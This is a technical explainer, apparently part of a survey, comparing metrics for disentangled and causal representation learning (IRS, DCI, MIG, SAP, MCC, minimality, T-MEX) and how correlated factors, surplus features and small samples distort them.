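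Physical test rigs do have that noise. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two computer-controlled devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, that run experiments unsupervised. The light tunnel has a coloured light source, two rotating polarizing filters that dim the light according to the angle between them, light sensors and a camera. The computer sets the colours and angles, so every change is a real intervention. The devices can collect millions of sensor readings or tens of thousands of images a day. Some confounding remains. In the wind tunnel, for example, changes in outside air pressure affect all the barometers at once.

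Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used the light tunnel to test three methods that aim to recover true factors from data. They ran the methods on real measurements, then on measurements from a noise-free simulator with the same inputs. For one method, they matched each factor to a learned feature and averaged the strength of the correlations, which gave 0.89 on simulated images and 0.29 on real ones. They attribute the drop to noise from the flickering light source and the sensors. The other two methods did poorly on both kinds of data. A network trained with the true inputs as labels could recover them reliably from the photographs, so the photographs did contain the necessary information.

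The researchers say that a failure in the light tunnel is more informative than a success, because a method that works in such a simple system may still fail elsewhere. They also chose how the inputs depend on one another, so the tunnel can't show whether assumptions about natural causes hold. Because of the noise, one image per combination of input settings isn't enough to estimate the IRS. Five inputs with ten settings each have 100,000 combinations. At 50,000 images a day, photographing each combination 100 times would take 200 days.

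### The 2019 experiment

Suter and colleagues tried the score on five variational autoencoders with ten features each, using dSprites. One was a standard model, and the other four had training objectives meant to encourage disentangled features. They took the settings from earlier work and did not tune them for robustness.

The interventional robustness score (IRS) was compared with three other scores. The feature-importance score trains random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict each factor, and is high if each feature helps to predict only one factor. The mutual-information score is high if each feature shares information with only one factor. The informativeness score measures how accurately the whole representation predicts the factors.

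| Model | IRS | Feature importance | Mutual information | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

β-TCVAE comes first on the IRS and last on feature importance. Part of the reason is that only a few of its ten features are active. The IRS average gives inactive features little weight, but a simple average counts them in full. If three features scored 0.5 and seven inactive ones scored 0, for example, the simple average would be 0.15, while an average that ignored the inactive features would be 0.5. Suter and colleagues also point out that the developers of β-TCVAE had not counted shape as a factor when they tuned it.

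Across the five models, informativeness never rises as the IRS rises. The most robust representation is also the least informative.

Five trained models are weak evidence about which training method is best. *A Sober Look* trained models with each method, using 50 random seeds at each of six settings. On average, the method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores, the method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

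The comparison of single features is more convincing. Across all 50 features, those with high mutual-information scores tended to have high IRS values too. One exception was a DIP-VAE feature that followed the scale of the shape almost linearly on average. It was in the top 18% on feature importance and the top 33% on mutual information, but in the bottom 4% on the IRS. Its value still changed a lot when scale was held fixed and position or orientation varied.

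They showed this by plotting the feature's mean against each nuisance factor, with a separate line for each value of scale. A robust feature would give flat lines. The lines were nearly flat for the same model's vertical position feature, but not for its scale feature. Since dSprites has no noise, the variation in the scale feature's mean can't be a sampling accident of the kind described above. The other two scores missed it because each nuisance factor alone had only a noisy relation to the feature, and part of the effect appeared only when several factors changed together. The experiment did not test whether a model built on this feature would make more mistakes.

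In larger comparisons, too, the IRS often disagrees with other scores. In *A Sober Look*, it correlated only weakly with most of them, and one version of DIP-VAE consistently had a lower IRS than the other methods while doing about as well on the other scores. Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders on each of their three image sets and found that most scores had weak or negative rank correlations with the IRS, including when the factors were independent. The exception was their own measure of minimality, the share of a feature's information that concerns its main factor, which had a strong positive correlation throughout.

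Researchers now tend to use the IRS as one of several scores. For example, *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* ranks models by their average position on four scores, of which only the IRS is based on interventions.

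## Scoring whether each feature follows a single factor

Most of the scores researchers report alongside the IRS depend on how features and factors are associated across a whole dataset, not on a feature's largest change. These scores often disagree with one another.

### Three properties

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, name three properties of a good representation. Disentanglement means that each feature captures at most one factor. Completeness means that each factor is captured by a single feature. Informativeness is how accurately the whole representation predicts the factors. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, independently proposed almost the same properties, which they call modularity, compactness and explicitness. Both sets of names are still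 in use. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) also uses these three properties, and notes that a stricter definition often works only for toy datasets with predefined factors.

Suppose the robot's objects differ only in shape and colour. A representation with two copies of a shape feature and one colour feature is modular but not compact. If one feature encodes both shape and colour and the others are constant, the representation is compact but not modular. A representation with only a shape feature isn't fully informative, because it doesn't encode colour.

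Ridgeway and Mozer argue that compactness should be optional. A single number for an object's angle jumps from 360 back to 0 as the object completes a turn, although its appearance barely changes, and using two features, the sine and cosine, avoids the jump. They add that requiring a minimal set of features can make a network harder to train. Carbonneau and colleagues agree, noting that factors such as lighting or a speaker's voice consist of many simpler attributes that nobody can fully list. Compactness also matters less for stability, because a spare copy of the shape feature causes the robot no problems, while a feature that mixes shape with colour will change when someone repaints the object.

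### Holding one factor fixed

Carbonneau and colleagues sort the scores into three families. One, which includes the IRS, compares groups of examples in which the analyst has fixed some factors and let the others vary.

*Beta-VAE* (Higgins et al., 2017) introduced an early score of this kind along with the training method of the same name. An analyst picks a factor, such as colour, and draws pairs of images that share a colour but are otherwise random. For each feature, the analyst averages the absolute difference between the two images over many pairs. A feature that depends only on colour has an average difference of zero. The analyst repeats this for every factor. The β-VAE score is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to identify the fixed factor from the average differences.

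*Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) shows that a representation can get a perfect score while missing a factor. The paper describes a model trained on simple shapes that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, scale and orientation. The model's three active features tracked both positions and scale, but not orientation. The representation still scored 100%, because the classifier could learn that orientation was the fixed factor whenever none of the three features had a difference close to zero.

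Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, uses groups of images that share one factor value. The analyst divides each feature by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, then records which feature varies least within the group. Each feature gets assigned to the factor that was most often fixed when it varied least. The score is the share of groups for which this assignment names the correct factor. (Kim and Mnih reported the error rate, but later papers report accuracy.)

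This rule takes no account of how much less the winning feature varies. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, built three features, each a weighted sum of the same three independent factors:

c₁ = 0.5g₁ + 0.4g₂ + 0.5g₃

c₂ = 0.4g₁ + 0.5g₂ + 0.5g₃

c₃ = 0.4g₁ + 0.4g₂ + 0.6g₃

Fixing g₁ leaves c₁ with 62% of its variance and the other two features with about 76%, so in a large enough group c₁ always keeps the smallest share of its variance. Likewise, c₂ keeps the smallest share when g₂ is fixed, and c₃ when g₃ is fixed. The FactorVAE score is therefore a perfect 1, although every feature depends heavily on every factor.

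### Predicting the factors from the features

Eastwood and Williams instead train a model to predict each factor from all the features, then look at which features the predictions rely on. Their framework is usually called DCI, after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. With K factors and L features, the steps are:

1. Train one predictor for each factor.
2. Record the importance Rᵢⱼ of feature i for predicting factor j. For a linear regression on standardised features, this is the size of the weight. For a random forest, it is how often the trees split on that feature.
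3. For each feature, divide its importances by their sum to get shares Pᵢⱼ.
4. Compute the feature's disentanglement score, Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.
5. Average these scores over the features, weighting each by its total importance.

The sum in step 4 is the negative of the entropy, which measures how evenly the importance is spread across factors. If 90% of a feature's importance is for shape and 10% is for colour, the entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47, so the feature scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The 10% for colour therefore lowers the score by almost half from the maximum of 1. The size of the drop also depends on the number of factors, because K is the base of the logarithm. With ten factors instead of two, a feature with the same 90–10 split scores 0.86.

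Completeness uses the same formula with features and factors swapped, so the shares are each feature's share of the importance in predicting one factor. If two of eight features are equally important for predicting an angle and the rest are irrelevant, the angle's completeness is 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67. Informativeness is based on the prediction error.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues raise two objections to the DCI disentanglement score. With 11 factors, a feature that gives 80% of its importance to one factor and 2% to each of the others scores only 0.60, although it clearly follows one factor. The weighted average can also hide a mixed feature. In their example, one feature has importances of 1 and 0 for two factors, and another has 0.01 and 0.09. The second feature scores 0.53 but has little weight, so the overall score is 0.957. Rescaling the importances before scoring, so that they add up to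 1 for each factor, weakens this example because the second feature's split becomes about 1 to 99 and it no longer counts as mixed.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, proposed a simpler score, separated attribute predictability (SAP), which tests one feature at a time. For each numerical factor, the analyst fits a straight line from each feature and computes its R². For a categorical factor, classification accuracy takes the place of R². Then:

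SAP = average over factors of (best feature's result − second-best feature's result)

Researchers designed the SAP score because the β-VAE score did not match what they saw when they varied one feature at a time and looked at the reconstructed images. Of two models trained on simple shapes, the one with visibly cleaner features had the lower β-VAE score (95.7 against 98.7) but the higher SAP score (0.55 against 0.19).

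Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a high SAP does not rule out a feature that captures several factors. A low SAP can also understate how well the features separate the factors. If each feature is its factor raised to the 15th power, the factors are perfectly separated and can be recovered exactly, but Sepliarskaia and colleagues got a SAP of 0.32 because a straight line fits such a curve badly.

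### Counting shared bits

Mutual information doesn't depend on the shape of the relation between feature and factor. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, used it to define the mutual information gap (MIG):

MIG = average over factors of (I₁ − I₂) / H

For each factor, I₁ and I₂ are the highest and second-highest mutual information that any feature shares with it. H is the factor's entropy, its uncertainty in bits before anyone looks at the features. Chen and colleagues subtract I₂ so that the score falls when several features share the information about a factor, whether the features are copies or the factors are mixed.

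Suppose the robot's objects have two equally common shapes and four equally common positions, so shape has an entropy of 1 bit and position has an entropy of 2 bits. The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between each factor and each of three features.

| Feature | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The gap for shape is (0.9 − 0.3)/1 = 0.6, and for position it is (1.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.7. The MIG is their average, 0.65.

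The modularity score of Ridgeway and Mozer compares the numbers in each row instead of each column:

modularity of feature i = 1 − (sum of Iᵢⱼ² over all factors except the best) / ((K − 1) · Iᵢ,best²)

Feature A scores 1 − 0.1²/0.9² = 0.99, feature B scores 0.56 and feature C scores 1, for an average of 0.85. Feature A has the same 90–10 split that gave a DCI score of 0.53, but it scores higher here because squaring makes small leaks barely affect the result. To measure explicitness, Ridgeway and Mozer train a simple classifier for each value of each factor, using all the features, and average how well the classifiers rank examples with that value above the rest.

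The feature z = s + 0.2c from earlier sections shows how much these scores can depend on their settings. With equal numbers of red and blue cubes and balls, z has a different value for each combination of shape and colour, so it shares 1 bit with each factor. If the only other feature is a constant, the MIG is a perfect 1, but the modularity of z is 0. To estimate mutual information from data, analysts usually sort feature values into bins. With two equal bins, 0 and 0.2 fall into one and 1 and 1.2 into the other, so the binned feature contains full information about shape but none about colour. The MIG then falls to 0.5 and the modularity of z rises to 1. The IRS of 0.83 reflects how far colour moves the feature, which mutual information doesn't measure.

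A feature that holds every factor can also get a high MIG in practice. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that strong regularisation pushed all the factors of a simple dataset into one feature and made the MIG large. The researchers excluded such models from their comparison.

The earlier feature that swaps cubes and balls against one background in 100 also has a perfect modularity of 1.

### Scores used to test recovery of the true factors

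Researchers in causal representation learning try to prove that a method recovers the true factors, and they mostly use two other scores. To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), an analyst takes the absolute correlation between every feature and every factor, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and averages the matched correlations. Gamella and colleagues used a score of this kind in their light-tunnel tests. Some researchers use rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values.

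The other score is R², this time from a regression that predicts each factor from all the features. It is one minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the factor's variance.

Choosing between these scores means choosing which transformations count as harmless. The table shows each score after a change to the features of a perfect representation of two independent factors, each spread evenly between −1 and 1.

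| Change to the features | MCC | MCC with ranks | R², linear regression | R², flexible regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder, rescale or reverse them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise each to the 15th power | 0.57 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Replace them with their sum and difference | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |

A high R² is therefore no evidence that features are separate. With two factors, features that mix both evenly still have an MCC of 0.71. For the circuit in the first section, the representation (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) would have an MCC of 1.

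*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) connects the DCI scores to the same classes of transformations. If there are as many features as factors, and disentanglement, completeness and informativeness all equal 1, then the representation recovers the factors up to reordering and a separate invertible transformation of each. This result assumes that the importance measure gives zero only to features the predictor does not use, which is not true of some popular measures. For example, if a feature helps some predictions and hurts others equally, its average contribution is zero even though the predictor uses it.

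### How easily a factor can be read out

Measured informativeness depends on the predictor used. When Eastwood and Williams tested a standard autoencoder trained on pictures of a teapot, the average error was 0.37 with a linear regression and 0.09 with a random forest. The features contained information that the linear model could not use. Raw pixels are the extreme case, because they contain everything the encoder could extract but usually require a complex model to interpret.

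DCI-ES adds a score for this, called explicitness (E), and one for size (S). The analyst trains a series of probes, which are models that read a factor from the representation, with increasing capacity. For random forests, capacity can be the maximum depth of the trees. Plotting the test error, or loss, against capacity gives a curve, and explicitness depends on the area A between the curve and its lowest point:

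E = 1 − A / (½ · capacity range · (baseline loss − best possible loss))

The baseline is the loss from guessing without using the features. Suppose it is 1, the best possible loss is 0, and probes with capacities 1, 2 and 3 have losses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The area is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the denominator is ½ · 2 · 1 = 1, and E is 0.5. If the simplest probe had reached the lowest loss, E would be 1.

By this definition, a constant representation also has an explicitness (E) of 1, because a higher-capacity probe never improves the predictions, so E is only meaningful alongside informativeness. When both equal 1 and the simplest probe is linear, the representation recovers the factors up to an invertible linear mixture.

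Eastwood and colleagues tested this on MPI3D's robot-arm photographs. They mixed the seven true factors linearly and almost evenly across seven features. With neural-network probes, this representation scored 0.13 for disentanglement but 1.0 for both informativeness and explicitness. How easily the factors can be read depends on the type of probe, however. With random forests, explicitness fell to 0.72, because decision trees split on one feature at a time and need many splits to undo a mixture.

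Size is the number of factors divided by the number of features. It matters because larger representations tend to be easier to read. Enlarging an autoencoder from 5 to 500 features raised its explicitness from 0.74 to 0.93.

Across 30 representations, explicitness correlated with average performance on 14 further tasks at 0.96 with linear probes and 0.88 with random forests. With neural-network probes, disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly with performance. However, the tasks were simple functions of the same seven factors, and the models that solved them were also simple, which probably favoured explicitness. None of the tasks included a change of environment.

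### Choosing between scores that disagree

Carbonneau and colleagues simulated using a score to choose a model. They trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of regularisation strength and number of features on Cars3D (rendered cars), and again on SmallNORB (photographed toys). They then ranked the 36 models by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores gave roughly opposite rankings. Even scores designed to measure the same property would have led researchers to choose different models.

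To find out why, they replaced trained encoders with formulas, so that they knew how good each representation was. When they mixed neighbouring factors evenly in pairs, the β-VAE score stayed at 1, because each factor still affected a distinct pair of features. When four features each held a copy of the same factor, DCI gave a compactness score of 1 with a linear regression, which used only one copy, and 0.4 with random forests. The MIG was 0 whether there were two copies or four. When the features were noise, DCI with a linear regression still scored above 0.3 for modularity and compactness.

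They judge DCI with random forests to be the best overall choice. It can handle nonlinear relations, requires no binning and gives a separate score for each property. However, it is the slowest of the scores they tested, and the analyst must tune the forests carefully to avoid overfitting. They recommend reporting each property and each factor separately, since an average can hide one badly encoded factor.

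Researchers disagree more deeply about whether a score should penalise rotation. Rotating a perfect representation can make each feature a weighted sum of several factors, but the factors are still independent directions in the space. Chen and colleagues designed the MIG to penalise this, while Carbonneau and colleagues think scoring should start by finding the right directions. The choice depends on how the representation will be used. An engineer who wants to delete the colour feature and keep the rest needs the factors to line up with individual features, but one who will train a linear model on top can use any rotation.

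In the robot's case, DCI disentanglement is a reasonable check on whether removing colour will damage shape. Completeness matters if someone wants to control shape with a single number. For an engineer who only needs accurate predictions, the relevant score is informativeness, along with explicitness if the final model must be simple or there are few labelled data. The MCC is suited to testing a theorem that guarantees separate factors, and R² to testing one that guarantees recovery up to a mixture. The IRS is still needed if rare colours or backgrounds could cause serious errors.

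### Why these scores need labels

Computing any of these scores requires knowing the true factors, but most of the methods being scored train without labels. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that the true factors can't be identified from data alone.

Suppose two independent factors, a and b, follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Then a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow that same curve. Any process that makes images from a and b can be rewritten to make the same images, equally often, from a′ and b′. An encoder with one feature for a and another for b is perfectly disentangled under the original description, but under the new one each feature depends equally on both factors. A method that uses only the images therefore cannot determine which description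 is correct.

The argument also works for factors that don't follow a bell curve. One can stretch each factor until it does, rotate as before, and reverse the stretching. Locatello and colleagues show that for any two or more independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution in which every new factor depends on every old one. A score that uses only the images and the features therefore has the same value whether the images are described by the original factors or by an alternative set, although the encoder is disentangled under only one of the two descriptions.

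The theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes. Real images may have structure that favours one description, and a method with suitable built-in assumptions could exploit it. To test whether existing methods did, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores, so they could not reliably identify the good models. Settings also transferred poorly between datasets. Settings chosen with one score and one random seed did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time on the same score and dataset, but only 59.3% of the time on a different dataset. When the score changed as well, the figure was 54.9%, little better than chance.

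The method rankings from 2017 and 2018 are now mainly of historical interest. Eastwood and Williams ranked InfoGAN, a method based on competing networks, narrowly ahead of β-VAE on their teapot images. Kim and Mnih found a better balance between disentanglement and image quality with FactorVAE than with β-VAE, and Chen and colleagues got higher MIG scores with β-TCVAE. In the larger study, which did not include InfoGAN, the methods' scores overlapped heavily and none was consistently best.

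Locatello and colleagues recommend that researchers state the assumptions and labels their methods rely on. They also suggest weaker supervision that doesn't require labelling every factor, such as groups of images known to share a factor, the order of frames in a video, or the results of acting on objects in a scene.

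## Correcting scores for correlated factors, extra features and small samples

Even when an analyst has labels for every factor, a score can be high for a mixed representation and low for a perfect one. Joshi and colleagues studied when this happens and reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and a related field, nonlinear independent component analysis. Twenty-five of the papers used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which averages the correlations between matched features and factors. Nine used R², two used DCI, and none used the mutual information gap (MIG) or T-MEX.

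To test the scores, they wrote encoders as formulas instead of training them, so that they knew exactly how each feature depended on the factors. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 examples. They propose that a good score should have four properties:

- A fixed encoder gets the same score however strongly the factors are correlated.
- The score is 1 if the features capture every factor that can vary freely, and below 1 if they miss one.
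- With enough data, surplus features don't change the score if the representation still recovers the same factors equally well.
- An encoder that ignores its input scores about 0, whatever the number of features and examples.

The table gives their verdicts.

| Score | Unaffected by correlated factors | Detects missing factors | Unaffected by surplus features | Near 0 for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
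| MCC | No | No | No | No |
| R² | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| MIG | No | No | No | Partly |
| T-MEX | Partly | No | No | Partly |

### Mixed features with a high score

Suppose two factors, g₁ and g₂, each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of ρ with each other. A representation mixes them:

z₁ = g₁ + 0.5g₂

z₂ = 0.5g₁ + g₂

The best matching pairs z₁ with g₁ and z₂ with g₂. The covariance of z₁ and g₁ is 1 + 0.5ρ, and the variance of z₁ is 1.25 + ρ. By symmetry, the other pair has the same correlation, so

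MCC = (1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

If the factors are uncorrelated, the MCC is 1/√1.25 = 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC for the same encoder is 1.45/√2.15 = 0.99. As the correlation approaches 1, the factors become interchangeable, so a mixture of the two correlates almost perfectly with either one. The MCC also approaches 1 as the correlation approaches −1. Its lowest value is 0.87, at a correlation of −0.5.

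Correlation between factors can also make the MCC high when a factor is missing. If both features are copies of g₁, the MCC is 0.50 when the factors are uncorrelated but 0.95 when their correlation is 0.9.

Other scores can instead be too low. In the simulations, DCI disentanglement was near zero for almost any mixture, so a mixed but complete representation looked useless. The MIG of a perfect representation fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose to 0.99, because each feature then shared information with several factors.

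The simplest check is to compute the correlations between the factors before scoring. If they are high but every combination of factors occurs, the analyst can recompute the score with the confounding weights used for the IRS, or on a subset where the factors are uncorrelated. For linear features, regressing each feature on all the factors at once also helps. In the example, this gives coefficients of 1 and 0.5 for z₁ at any correlation short of ±1, so the mixing is visible.

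Joshi and colleagues recommend R² when factors are correlated. In the example, R² is 1 at both correlations, which is correct if a linear mixture is acceptable. But R² can't show whether the encoder mixes factors, and correlation still affects it when a factor is missing. If the encoder outputs two copies of g₁ and the correlation is 0.9, they predict g₂ with an R² of 0.81. The average over both factors is then 0.91, compared with 0.50 if the factors were uncorrelated.

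### Missing factors that don't lower the score

When a representation has fewer features than factors, the version of the MCC that Joshi and colleagues tested averages only over the matched pairs, so it was 1 for a representation that kept one factor out of ten. R² was about 0.1 for the same representation, because its one feature could predict only one factor.

They also prove that, with unlimited data, DCI disentanglement and completeness stay at 1 when independent factors are missing. No feature helps to predict a missing factor, so that factor gets no weight in either average. In their simulations with 1,000 examples, however, DCI disentanglement fell as they removed factors, possibly because predictors can assign importance to features that don't help. Reporting prediction accuracy separately for each factor is a more reliable way to find a missing one.

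A missing factor can be harmless if the other factors determine it. In the circuit from the first section, temperature determines resistance, and voltage equals current times resistance. Only two of the four factors can vary freely, so features for temperature and current contain all the information. Joshi and colleagues tested two such cases with ten factors. When the missing factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1. When it depended on two other factors, every score either fell as if an independent factor were missing or didn't change.

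A more flexible regression with more data might learn a relation like voltage = current × resistance, so R² doesn't have to fail here. An analyst who knows the relation can also remove the redundant factor before scoring.

### Scores that depend on the number of features

With five factors mixed linearly into the features, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, even though each feature was still a mixture. A likely reason is that, among 50 random mixtures, a few are dominated by a single factor, and the predictors rely on those.

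The MCC can instead fall when several features encode each factor, because it matches each factor with only one feature. It was about 0.85 when two features encoded each factor as a sine and cosine. With ten features per factor, it was about 0.65, although the factors could still be recovered exactly. R² collapsed when the extra features were nonlinear functions of several factors. Only rescaled copies of existing features left all three scores unchanged.

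Extra features affect comparisons between trained models, which often differ in size. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* compares a new speech model with larger models that have 768 features. The researchers scored the larger models twice, first with all their features and then after using principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the features to the same number as in the new model. On simulated vowels, the DCI disentanglement of wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on 960 hours of speech, fell from 0.89 to 0.38 after this reduction.

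However, PCA also changes the features being scored, replacing them with weighted sums of the originals. On recordings of real speech, it raised the score of another model, HuBERT, from 0.35 to 0.43. A better control is a representation with the same number of features and a known amount of mixing. For example, the analyst can randomly mix the true factors into 768 features and check whether the trained model scores higher. It makes sense to score each sine and cosine pair as a group.

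### Noise with a high score

Joshi and colleagues also scored random numbers that had no relation to the factors. The MCC was 0.83 when there were as many features as factors and twice as many examples as features.

This happens because sample correlations are rarely exactly zero, and the MCC selects the largest ones. For n examples, the correlation between a factor and an unrelated feature typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. With m features to choose from, and many more features than factors, the expected MCC is at least about

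√(2 ln m / n)

The formula gives only 0.48 for the case where the measured value was 0.83. The paper attributes the gap to an approximation that is loose when there are few features and that assumes less extreme correlations than small samples produce.

They conclude that the ratio of features to examples determines the inflation, and they distrust any MCC computed with a ratio above 0.1. But the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of features, so the same ratio can give very different results. At a ratio of 0.5, it gives 0.48 for 10 features and 20 examples, but 0.11 for 500 features and 1,000 examples. For 300 examples and 4,096 features, the number they give for a Llama language model, it gives 0.24. Computing the score of a random encoder with the same number of features and examples is safer than relying on the ratio.

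R² stayed near zero for noise because it is computed on examples that the regression hasn't seen. DCI disentanglement was moderately inflated. The MCC was stable from about 100 examples in most settings, while DCI needed about 500 and the MIG gave no result with 50. A stable MCC can still be too high, since surplus features and correlated factors inflate it at any sample size.

The speech researchers estimated chance levels by replacing the features with random noise and, separately, by shifting the list of labels so that each example got another example's labels. Shifting preserves the features and the correlations between factors but breaks the link between features and factors. DCI disentanglement grew with the number of features even for a random representation. The IRS and modularity had high chance levels, and some of the trained models did not exceed them. An IRS of 0.5 is therefore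 hard to interpret without the chance level.

A score can be rescaled so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect result stays 1:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For example, an MCC of 0.60 with a chance level of 0.24 becomes 0.47. This corrects for noise but not for correlated factors.

### Minimality and sufficiency

Almudévar and Ortega designed two scores for data with dependent factors. Minimality is the share of a feature's information that concerns one factor, and sufficiency is the share of a factor's information that one feature contains. For feature Z, factor Y and observation X:

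minimality = I(Z; Y) / I(Z; X)

sufficiency = I(Z; Y) / I(Y; X)

If the encoder always gives the same output for the same image, and the image determines the factor, the denominators are the entropies of Z and Y. To score a whole representation for minimality, the analyst takes each feature's highest value over the factors and averages these values over the features. The sufficiency score is the average over factors of each factor's highest value over the features.

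Once the shape is known, a feature with a minimality of 1 for shape gives no further information about colour or any nuisance. The scores therefore don't penalise a representation for correlation between the factors themselves, as with the 3D printer that makes 90% of cubes red and 90% of balls blue. A representation with one perfect feature for shape and another for colour has a minimality and sufficiency of 1. Its MIG is only 0.47, because the colour feature also carries 0.53 bits of information about shape.

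The test used 5,000 examples and four factors with five values each. One setting controlled how strongly the factors depended on one another, and another controlled how much each feature mixed them. Only the minimality and sufficiency scores were 1 for perfect features at every level of dependence. At the highest level, however, the test's formula makes all four factors identical, so no score could show which feature follows which factor. FactorVAE, MIG, SAP and modularity all fell short of their maximum at that level, but this is weak evidence against them.

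In another test, adding increasing amounts of noise to perfect features lowered only the minimality score. The other scores compare features with listed factors, so they miss unlabeled nuisances. Minimality detects them because its denominator includes all the information in the feature.

They trained 36 encoders on each of three image sets, combining six network architectures with six training methods. They measured how accurately a random forest, trained on 1,000 examples, could predict each factor from a single feature. When the factors were independent, most scores ranked the encoders much as this accuracy did. As the researchers made the factors more dependent, only sufficiency kept a stable correlation with accuracy. This is good evidence that sufficiency remains reliable when factors are correlated, but not that it predicts anything very different from this accuracy, since both measure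 how well a single feature determines a factor.

The strong correlation between minimality and the IRS is more informative because the two scores measure different things. Changing the number of bins had almost no effect on this correlation.

Minimality and IRS agree over whole encoders but can disagree about a single feature. For example, the feature that swaps cubes and balls against one background in 100 has a minimality of 0.92 and an IRS of −0.98. Minimality also doesn't measure how far a feature moves. With fine enough bins, a colour effect of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.2.

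Minimality can also change while the encoder stays the same. The feature z = s + 0.2c, where s is shape and c is colour, has a minimality of 0.50 if the printer chooses colours at random. If 90% of cubes are red and 90% of balls are blue, minimality rises to 0.68, because colour then adds less information beyond shape. The feature's IRS is 0.83 in both cases.

Almudévar and Ortega want this increase. They argue that if bananas are nearly always yellow, a feature that mixes shape and colour still carries information almost only about shape. Joshi and colleagues count such a change as an error, because the score should describe the encoder. The first view is reasonable for someone who will use the feature on the same population. But a new warehouse may buy from a different printer, which could change how the factors are correlated. To measure stability across environments, it is therefore better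 to compute minimality on data where the factors are independent, or at least report it at several levels of dependence.

Small samples can also make a feature appear to share information with an unrelated factor. If the feature is sorted into 20 bins and the factor has five equally common values, they will appear to share more than half a bit when there are 100 examples, but only about 0.01 bits when there are 5,000. Almudévar and Ortega note that the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in a factor or feature.

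### Counting unexpected dependences

T-MEX, the score of Yao and colleagues, compares two tables with a row for each feature and a column for each factor. If V holds the expected results of the conditional independence tests and W the actual results, with 1 for dependence and 0 for independence, then

T-MEX = number of entries where V and W differ

A lower score is therefore better. In the example with z₁ and z₂, each feature should depend on one factor but depends on both, so with enough data T-MEX is 2 whether the factors are uncorrelated or have a correlation of 0.9. The correlated case is harder to test, because only 19% of the variance of g₂ remains once g₁ is known. If the features are noisy, detecting the same effect takes about five times as many examples as in the uncorrelated case.

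A correct representation doesn't always score 0. Let α be the test's false-alarm rate, and let β be its power, the chance that it detects a real dependence. Then for a correct representation,

expected T-MEX ≤ α · (number of 0s in V) + (1 − β) · (number of 1s in V)

With ten features that each follow one of ten factors, V has 90 zeros. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the expected T-MEX score can be 4.5 even if the tests have perfect power. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests when all the tests use the same examples. Anyone comparing T-MEX scores should also check that they come from tables of the same size.

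Yao and colleagues tried the score on a simulated causal problem, estimating the effect of a treatment on an outcome when a hidden factor influenced both. A learned feature was meant to measure only that factor so that the analyst could adjust for it. They compared three versions of the feature, each on 50 datasets of 4,096 examples.

| Feature | Mean T-MEX | R² for the intended factor | R² for two other factors |
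|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Trained for only 51 steps | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| Fully trained, then deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

The fully trained feature predicts the other two factors well because the intended factor causes them. The mixed feature predicts them less well, so it would seem to have less leakage if judged by R². T-MEX ranks the mixed feature last, and the error in the estimated treatment effect followed T-MEX closely.

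They also used videos from a randomised experiment on whether exposure to a chemical changes how ants groom one another. They trained 2,400 classifiers to recognise grooming, kept those more than 80% accurate, and tested whether the predictions depended on the treatment once the true behaviour was known. Classifiers that passed gave better estimates of the treatment effect on average (p = 0.0047). The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the classifiers all used the same 44 videos and were not independent.

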